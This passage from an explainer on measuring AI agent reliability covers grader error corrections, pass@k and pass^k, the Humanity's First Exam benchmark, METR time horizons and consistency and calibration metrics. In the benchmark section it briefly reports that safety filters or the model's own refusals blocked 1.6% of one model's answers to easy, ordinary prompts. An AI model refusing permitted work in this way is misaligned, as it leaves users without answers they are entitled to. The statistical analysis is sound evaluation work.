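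Comparing a grader with people is more informative than comparing it with another model, provided the people judge without seeing the grader's output. In Rosset and colleagues' study, annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers say the grader had found failures that the annotators missed. That is plausible, but people also tend to defer to a verdict they have just read, so the annotators' original verdicts are the safer reference.

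### Missing evidence and missing categories

A grader's accuracy also depends on how much of the trajectory it receives. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took trajectories that model graders had judged correctly and hid part of the record, as many agent systems do in practice. When they merged several steps into one, the graders lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts, giving either a wrong answer or no usable one. The loss was 30.9% when they hid work delegated to another agent and 20.3% when they cut down the earlier history. Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

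In other cases, the grader detects a fault but its verdict doesn't reflect it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the automated quality gate flagged none.

The model grader noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The grader's rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use the rubric scores, because its developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed checks. With this rubric and gate, a more capable model would have made no difference.

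### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

If testers know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the success rate it reports, in the same way that *SALUS* corrected its count of faulty tasks. Let t be the agent's true success rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The grader passes a share s of the successes and a share 1 − c of the failures, so the observed rate p is

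p = ts + (1 − t)(1 − c)

Solving for t gives

t = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 70% of an agent's trials. The agent's true success rate is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.65, or about 61.5%. In 1,000 trials, the agent succeeded about 615 times, and the grader passed 585 of these along with 115 of the 385 failures. This grader scores agents too high if their true rate is below about 86% and too low if it is above that.

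Rosset and colleagues did not apply the correction, but they reported the figures needed to do so. On WebTailBench, a suite of web tasks, the suite's own grader passed 39.6% of the trials by an agent called Fara-7B, and the Universal Verifier passed 23.2%. On the 140 trajectories in the table, which came from the same agent and suite, the Universal Verifier had a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.99. Correcting its score with these values gives a pass rate of about 33%. Its original score was therefore about ten percentage points too low, even though it almost never passed a failed trial.

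### Agents that almost always succeed

Grader errors matter most when an agent is very reliable. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the observed success rate is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 94.1%. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials scores 94.9%, and a perfect agent scores 95%. If these agents handle refunds, the first gives customers a wrong refund ten times as often as the second, but their observed rates differ by less than one percentage point.

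The correction can recover the 99%, but only if testers know the sensitivity very precisely. If they estimate it at 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 97.9%, which doubles the apparent number of failures. If they estimate it at 94%, the corrected rate is 100.1%, which is impossible.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If n is the number of trials the grader scored, and people have labelled m₁ true successes and m₀ true failures to measure its errors, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

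[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + t²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

With 200 labels of each kind and unlimited graded trials, the 95% confidence interval for this agent is about 3.3 points either side of 99%. Narrowing it to half a point either side would take about 8,800 labelled successes. People could reach the same precision without using the model grader by labelling about 1,500 of the agent's trials.

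The grader is more useful here as a filter. In 1,000 trials it will fail about 59, of which only nine or ten are real failures. Someone who reads those 59 trajectories can clear the ones it failed wrongly, and will on average miss one real failure in 20. This assumes the grader's specificity stays at 95% for the agent's rare failures, which may be subtler than the ones testers used to measure it.

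### What the correction assumes

The correction requires s + c to be greater than 1, which means the grader does better than chance. The coffee brand's gate passed everything, so s + c − 1 was zero and the formula was undefined. Zhang and colleagues note that no correction can recover a defect rate from a gate that always reports zero defects.

Testers also need enough labels of both kinds. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to a model that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, people had labelled only three titles that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

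The assumption that error rates stay the same beyond the labelled sample, which *SALUS* also relied on, is the hardest to meet. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, measures a GPT-5.4 classifier's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review comments and assumes the same rates for 65,704 pairs. Changing the grader or switching to a different agent can break this assumption.

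Suppose two airline agents both succeed 60% of the time, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. Agent A describes its failures persuasively, so the grader's specificity is 0.70 for A and 0.90 for B. The grader passes 69% of A's trials and 61% of B's. If the testers correct both scores with the average specificity of 0.80, they get 65.3% and 54.7%. The correction widens the gap between two equally good agents from 8 points to nearly 11, because it divides every difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here.

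*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case in real data. Two models answered biology questions from an exam-style benchmark, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval became too wide to be useful.

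### Prediction-powered inference

Testers can also correct the grader's pass rate with prediction-powered inference, which doesn't require estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the agent's trials, and testers subtract the difference between the grader's and people's pass rates in that sample from the grader's overall pass rate. If the grader passes 70% of all trials, and passes 140 of 200 labelled trials where people pass 123, the difference is 17/200, or 8.5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 61.5%.

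Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this gives a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less weight when its verdicts are only weakly related to the true outcome. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

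Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because prediction-powered inference gives inaccurate estimates if successes are more common in the labelled sample than in the full set of trials. The effect can be large, as with Fara-7B. People passed about 58% of its 140 labelled trajectories, while the Universal Verifier passed about 40%, an undercount of 18 points. Prediction-powered inference adds those 18 points to the verifier's 23.2% pass rate on the full suite, giving 41%, compared with 33% from Rogan–Gladen.

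A team that can label a random sample of each agent's trials should therefore use prediction-powered inference. Reusing old labels for a new agent requires Rogan–Gladen, which assumes that the grader's error rates stay constant. Fiedler's results suggest testing that assumption on some of the new agent's trials first.

### How errors may compound

Correcting for the grader still leaves errors in the tasks and in the simulated customers. Caban argues that these losses multiply. The argument treats an evaluation as three layers and gives each a validity between 0 and 1:

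- V₁, for task generation, is 1 minus the share of the test that someone would have to replace to get the ideal mix of tasks.
- V₂, for execution in a simulated setting, measures how closely an agent's results with simulated users match its results with real ones.
- V₃, for grading, is the chance-corrected agreement between the grader and an independent human reference.

If each layer passes on only a fraction of the valid signal it receives, and the layers fail independently, the validity of the whole evaluation is at most

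V₁ × V₂ × V₃

With losses of 30%, 20% and 25%, the bound is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.42. Caban calls it a conceptual model, not a proved theorem. Caban also says it may be too generous when one company's models generate the tasks, simulate the users and grade the results, because those models may share biases that measuring each layer separately would miss.

Dependence can also make the bound too strict, which Caban doesn't allow for. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are faulty and the grader misjudges 30 trials. If the two problems are independent, about 49 results are sound (0.7 × 0.7). If the grader errs on exactly the faulty tasks, 70 are sound, and if the problems never coincide, only 40 are. The product is a reasonable guess when nobody knows how the errors overlap, but the true number can be higher.

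The inputs are also weak. Caban's V₁ of 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks comes from the do-nothing agent's 38% score on the airline tasks. V₃ is undefined for suites graded by fixed code, because there is no second rater to compare with the code. As a result, Caban could not calculate the product for any of the study's five benchmark configurations.

A team that uses a model grader can measure all three layers for its own suite. Caban suggests asking experts to review 100 tasks, running at least 50 tasks with both real and simulated users, and comparing the grader with people on a sample of trials. If the product of the three measurements is 0.50 or less, Caban advises against basing important decisions on the suite without independent validation, but offers no evidence for that threshold. The individual measurements are more useful than their product because the team can use them to identify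 which layer to repair.

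## Succeeding every time: how repeated trials are scored

Even with sound tasks and an accurate grader, a single trial shows only what the agent did once. If the airline runs the gold member's refund request ten times, the agent may decline eight times and cancel the reservation twice.

### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to

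e^(z_i / T)

Suppose the software is choosing between only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so by convention the software always picks the token with the highest score.

A model at temperature zero should therefore repeat itself exactly, but often it doesn't. Computers round numbers during a calculation, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers, which shifts the token scores very slightly. The shift matters only when two tokens are almost tied. The model may then choose the other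 token, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. An agent can produce thousands of tokens in one trajectory, so there are many chances for a near tie.

The agent's surroundings vary between trials too, whatever the agent's own temperature setting. The simulated customer in τ-bench may argue differently each time, and an agent on the open web may find that a page has changed or failed to load.

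### pass@k and pass^k

Testers summarise repeated trials with two quantities. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the agent succeeds with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p, but they diverge quickly as k increases. With p = 0.8 and k = 8, pass@k is 99.9997% and pass^k is 16.8%.

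The pass@k metric suits a programmer who can ask for eight versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that works. An airline should use pass^k, because a correct decision on the second attempt doesn't recover money the agent wrongly refunded on the first.

In practice nobody knows p. Testers run n trials, count c successes and estimate the two quantities from those counts. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the estimators are

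pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

They come from counting the ways to draw k of the n trials without replacement. There are C(n, k) possible draws, of which C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures.

### Eight successes in ten trials

For the agent that declined the refund in eight trials out of ten, the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight trials from ten avoids both failures. Raising the agent's success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power instead gives 16.8%, more than seven times as much.

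The 16.8% comes from treating the observed 80% as the agent's true success rate. The estimator makes no such assumption. Instead, it gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Suppose the true rate really is 80% and the testers run their ten trials again and again:

| Successes in ten trials | How often this happens | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
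| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

The average of the estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 0.8^8, or about 16.8%. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power gives an average of 28.7% over the same repetitions. This is too high because a lucky set of trials raises the result by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

The estimator therefore works well for a suite of many tasks, where the errors on individual tasks roughly cancel out, but it is nearly useless for a single task. With ten trials and k = 8, it can only return 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, while the true value is 16.8%. About one time in nine, this agent, which fails one trial in five on average, will pass all ten trials and get an estimate of 100%.

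So for that one task, 16.8% is a more sensible guess than 2.2% at the probability that the agent would decline the gold member's request eight times running, but it is still rough. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 94% (95% confidence interval), which puts pass^8 between 0.3% and 63%. Only more trials of the task would narrow that range.

### Two agents with the same average

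Two very different agents can also have the same average success rate over a whole suite. For example, agent A might always succeed at 80% of the tasks and always fail at the rest, while agent B succeeds 80% of the time at every task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 16.8% |

An airline would normally prefer A. If A goes wrong whenever two passengers on one booking hold different kinds of ticket, a few repeated trials will reveal the pattern, and the airline can send those bookings to its staff. B's failures have no pattern, so staff would have to review all of its decisions. B is also easier to exploit. A customer who isn't entitled to a refund can keep asking, and if B approves the request one time in five, she has an 83% chance of getting one within eight attempts.

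The programmer with a good set of tests would prefer B because it will solve every task within a few attempts, while A will never solve the fifth task. A customer with a legitimate request that A can't handle would also be better off with B.

pass^8 favours A only when the same task keeps coming back. If eight customers bring eight tasks chosen at random from a large suite, either agent has a 16.8% chance of serving all eight correctly. Airlines do receive the same few kinds of request over and over, so the repeated case matters to them, but pass^k should not be mistaken for the chance of an unbroken run across different tasks.

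### Humanity's First Exam

The largest recent study of this kind, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. The benchmark comes from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, and 316 of its prompts include an image. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

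The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that change names, word order or visual details but require the same reasoning. The team selected them in several steps:

- They collected widely shared examples of simple AI mistakes from social media, worked out which basic abilities were involved, and wrote new seed prompts for each ability.
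- They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail. This left 321 seeds.
- They wrote four variants of each seed, again keeping only variants that at least one model had failed, and completed 315 families.
- Four people attempted each seed without calculators or other aids. The team dropped 64 families whose seed fewer than three of the four people solved.
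- An audit removed another 115 families, for reasons such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. The team then cut one variant from each remaining family, usually the easiest if none had a fault.

Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools and at the provider's default settings, so some of the variation between answers comes from random sampling. An older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the answers with the reference.

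Kelly and colleagues extended the two measures from prompts to families. Family pass@4 is the chance of at least one correct answer when a model attempts each of the four prompts four times. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 answers are correct, which they estimate by multiplying the four prompts' pass^4 values. Suppose a model answers three prompts correctly in all six attempts and the fourth in five of six. The fourth prompt's pass^4 is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4), or 5/15, so one wrong answer in 24 lowers the family pass^4 from 100% to 33%.

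| Model | Single attempt (pass@1) | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

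The table shows the five best of the 18 models, the weakest, and two from Anthropic. The 95% confidence intervals for family pass^4 extend four to eight points on either side, so the exact order near the top is uncertain, but the larger differences are clear. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt but more than 29 points behind when all 16 answers have to be right. Part of that gap is because safety filters or the model's own refusals blocked 1.6% of Opus 5.5's answers, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

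Kelly and colleagues conclude from the near-perfect family pass@4 scores that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail these tasks. But family pass@4 is a very low bar, since a model needs only one correct answer in 16, to any of four prompts. The single-prompt results are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 is 97.9% and its pass^4 is 97.5%, so there are hardly any prompts that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and asking it again would seldom help. It resembles agent A, and practically always fails about 2% of the prompts. If its errors had been spread evenly over the prompts, its pass^4 would have been about 91.5%.

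Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is more like agent B, with a pass@4 of 83.6% and a pass^4 of 52.6%. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the rest comes from prompts that it failed only sometimes.

Even the consistent failures are usually limited to one prompt in a family. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three every time. Different models also tend to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which had 78 failed answers out of 108, while the other three prompts together had only 11. Such a pattern can point to a faulty answer key, but this family had passed the manual audit, so the prompt may instead contain something that current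 models misread.

### Mostly errors of sight

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The nine best models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% on families with images.

Some of this concentration reflects the benchmark's composition, since 58% of the prompts have images. Claude Fable 5.2, which classified the causes, was also one of the 18 models tested. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification, the two models agreed on the cause in 84% of cases (kappa 0.81) and found almost the same share of visual errors. People only spot-checked the labels, so they could have missed a mistake that both models made. However, the scores by prompt type, which don't depend on the labels, support the same conclusion.

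People showed the opposite pattern. On the 315 candidate seeds, they did best on the visual ones (84% correct) and worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%). This makes it hard for an airline to predict a model's mistakes from how difficult a task seems to a person.

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers helps with some errors much more than others. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from its low reasoning setting to its high one raised its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic prompts, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual prompts.

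### Can an exam of single answers tell us about agents?

The 18 models in this study answered one question at a time and did not act as agents. Kelly and colleagues chose this format so that the results would reflect the models and not the tools or software around them, and they list agent tasks as future work. They also argue that a basic mistake can ruin a longer task, and cite the study by Rabanser and colleagues, in which agents' consistency improved more slowly than their accuracy.

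The format isolates the model, but the scores don't translate directly into an agent's reliability. An agent with tools can enlarge an image or count letters with a line of code, so it may avoid errors the model makes on the exam. It can also misuse a tool, an error the exam doesn't test for.

The choice of prompts is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to read the scores as failure rates. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model had already failed it, so models fail far more often on the benchmark than they would on a random sample of easy questions. They acknowledge this and describe the benchmark as a test of elementary tasks chosen to expose blind spots. They filtered the prompts because tasks that every model already passes would reveal nothing. In defence of the results, they point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after prompt collection ended, and that seeds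 and variants were about equally hard for the models.

That answers the suspicion that the team had tailored the prompts to the models in the table, though it doesn't make the prompts typical. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is useful for comparing it with other models, but it probably fails less often on everyday questions of similar difficulty than the exam suggests.

It is also unclear how people would score on the same measure, because nobody asked them to repeat the questions. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds that remained in the benchmark. Someone who made independent mistakes at that rate would answer correctly 16 times in a row only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably aren't independent, so this figure isn't an estimate of human reliability, but it does show that 100% would be a demanding standard for anyone.

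### Long tasks multiply small errors

An agent has to get many steps right within a single trial. If a task has m steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failed step makes the whole task fail, the chance of success is p^m. This is the same formula as pass^k, with steps in place of trials.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
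| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete about nine in ten refund conversations of ten steps each. Its chance of completing eight such conversations in a row is 0.99^80, or about 45%. To finish a task of 100 steps 95% of the time, it could fail at most about one step in 1,950.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% doesn't belong in this formula, because it comes from prompts selected for their difficulty, and most steps in an agent's work are not like that. The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error, but a coding agent that sees a failed test can fix its mistake. If an agent with 99% success per step notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its success over 100 steps rises from 36.6% to 90.5%. For long tasks, catching errors can therefore matter as much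 as avoiding them. Some steps can't be repaired, though, such as deleting a database that has no backup. An early mistake can also cause later ones, because the agent builds on it.

The exact numbers depend on these assumptions, but an agent's success rate will usually fall as its tasks get longer. A claim that an agent is "95% reliable" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the length of the tasks.

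### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, builds task length into its main measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Leading models such as OpenAI's o3 then had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also includes an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times in five.

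According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR found these lengths by running each model about eight times on each task and fitting a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time humans take. The horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

In 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task suite has few very long tasks, that the human times for these are often guesses, and that the best models now solve nearly everything in it. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,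 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Compounding explains part of the gap. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, and h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^(t/h)

This reaches 80% when t is about 0.32h. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25.

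The rest of the gap probably arises because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Some short tasks need a skill that the model lacks, so it fails them however quickly a person could do them. The average success rate then rises more slowly as tasks get shorter than compounding alone would predict, and it reaches 80% only on much shorter tasks. As with agents A and B, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours may reliably complete half of the two-hour tasks and reliably fail the other half, rather than have an even chance on each one.

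An airline would want much more than 80% from an agent that issues refunds. A curve of METR's type has the form

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls with length. GPT-5's two horizons imply a b of about 0.81. Extending the curve would put its 90% horizon at about nine minutes and its 99% horizon at about half a minute.

Those last two figures show how quickly the permitted length shrinks, but they are not measurements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. In that range, which includes GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in the horizon. An airline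 that needs 99% reliability on five-minute refund requests would have to run many trials of such requests, because it can't work out a model's reliability on them from its 50% horizon.

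## Consistency, robustness, confidence and the severity of errors

A success rate measures how often an agent fails, but not how consistently it fails, how confident it is when wrong, or how severe its errors are. For example, two airline agents might each mishandle 5% of requests, but one reports low confidence when it is wrong and makes mistakes that cost a few dollars, while the other reports full confidence and occasionally cancels the wrong customer's flight. Rabanser and colleagues designed their study to measure such differences.

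### Four properties from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues surveyed reliability practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making, rail signalling and industrial process control. They found four concerns that recur under different names:

- Consistency means that a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, requires flight-critical software to be deterministic.
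- Robustness means that performance declines gradually, not suddenly, when conditions get worse. Aircraft makers test sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.
- Predictability means that people know in advance how a system tends to fail, and ideally that the system can detect when it is likely to. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could go wrong.
- Safety means that failures do limited harm. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

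"Safety" here covers only the damage an agent does while attempting legitimate tasks. It excludes deliberate attacks and the wider question of an AI system's values.

The study divides the four properties into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

| Property | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
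| | Action mix | Whether the attempts use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether the attempts take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay stable |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, relative to normal |
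| | Prompt | Accuracy when the instruction is reworded, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

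The overall score is

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

The consistency score is the average of the outcome, trajectory and resource scores. The two action metrics together count as one of these three scores. The predictability score is the Brier score alone. The overall average does not include safety.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on tasks from GAIA and on the 26 clean τ-bench airline tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also varied the conditions. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations, and a fault injector disrupted tool calls with a probability of 0.2. Other software changed the tools' formats, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM and `flight_number`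 became `flightNumber`. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the trajectory for broken rules.

### Consistency, and the reward for always failing

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². With five attempts, an agent scores 1 for five successes, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three.

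An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task on which the attempts did not all have the same result. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the formula used a variance estimate meant for inferring the variance of an unknown population. For pass-or-fail data, this estimate always exceeded the maximum it was divided by. Four readers independently reported the mistake.

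Even with five attempts, the scores make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but it averages 0.2 because it sometimes gets the same result in four or five attempts by chance. An agent with a true success rate of 80% should score 0.36 but averages 0.49.

More seriously, an agent that fails every time gets full marks for consistency. On GAIA, Princeton lists one agent with 12.9% accuracy and another with 79.2%, and both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. The score can also fall as an agent improves. If its chance of success on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its true consistency drops from 0.64 to 0. This fairly describes how predictable the result is, but an airline would still prefer the improved agent. pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only tasks on which every attempt succeeds.

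The trajectory metrics compare the agent's actions across attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent looks up the customer, then the reservation, then other flights in one attempt, and swaps the first two steps in another. Both attempts contain the same mix of actions, so the score for the mix is 1. The score for order uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. The score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer sequence. Here the edit distance is 2 and each sequence has three steps, so the score is 1/3.

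Averaged over both suites, agents scored 0.77 to 0.90 for consistency in their mix of actions but only 0.58 to 0.78 for consistency in the order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose what to do but not when to do it. But the two scores use different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show how much of the variation is in the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

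### Robustness as a ratio

Each robustness score divides accuracy under the changed conditions by normal accuracy, and caps the result at 1:

robustness = min(changed accuracy / normal accuracy, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% when conditions change has a robustness of 0.90, while one that stays at 20% scores 1. Yet the first agent is still about four times as likely to handle a customer's typo-filled request correctly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a real example, with an accuracy of 20.5% and a robustness of 0.98. An agent that solves only the easiest tasks may well keep solving them when conditions change.

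The cap removes chance improvements but not chance declines, so even an agent unaffected by the changes will score slightly below 1 on average.

Most agents scored close to 1 for coping with faults, but the test was easier than the 20% fault rate suggests. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the fault injector retries a disrupted call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding. Only 10.5% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore reach the agent. About 2% of all calls fail for good, and an agent that makes ten calls has a 19% chance of seeing at least one failure.

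Rewording the instruction reduced accuracy more, especially on GAIA, where prompt scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA had a prompt score of 0.77, which implies that its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's short list of tools limits how far a misreading can lead an agent off course, whereas an agent on the open web may start a completely different search. Some of the drop may come from flaws in the paraphrases. The only filtering the study describes removed formatting artefacts and very short texts, so a paraphrase that lost a detail would count against the agent.

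### Confidence that matches and confidence that separates

The predictability metrics measure whether people can use an agent's stated confidence. To measure calibration, testers sort the attempts into ten bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of attempts.

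Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Princeton's *Methodology* counts a tie as half, so confidence that carries no information scores 0.5.

The Brier score is based on the squared distance between confidence and result. If c is the confidence in an attempt, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

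Statisticians usually leave out the "1 −", so that lower is better.

Suppose two airline agents each handle ten refund requests and get eight right and two wrong. Agent A reports 80% confidence every time. Agent B reports 60% on each request it gets right and 30% on each it gets wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the eight successes | 80% | 60% |
| Confidence on the two failures | 80% | 30% |
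| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.840 | 0.854 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which two requests it got wrong. Agent B is badly underconfident, but a reviewer who checked its low-confidence decisions would catch both mistakes. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, so a team that looked only at the predictability score could not tell the agents apart.

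The Brier score also rises with accuracy. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can score 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence on every task, and one that succeeds 95% of the time can score 0.95 by always reporting 95%. The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, has a Brier score of 0.80 and a discrimination of 0.57. It would have scored higher, about 0.84, if it had reported 79% confidence on every task.

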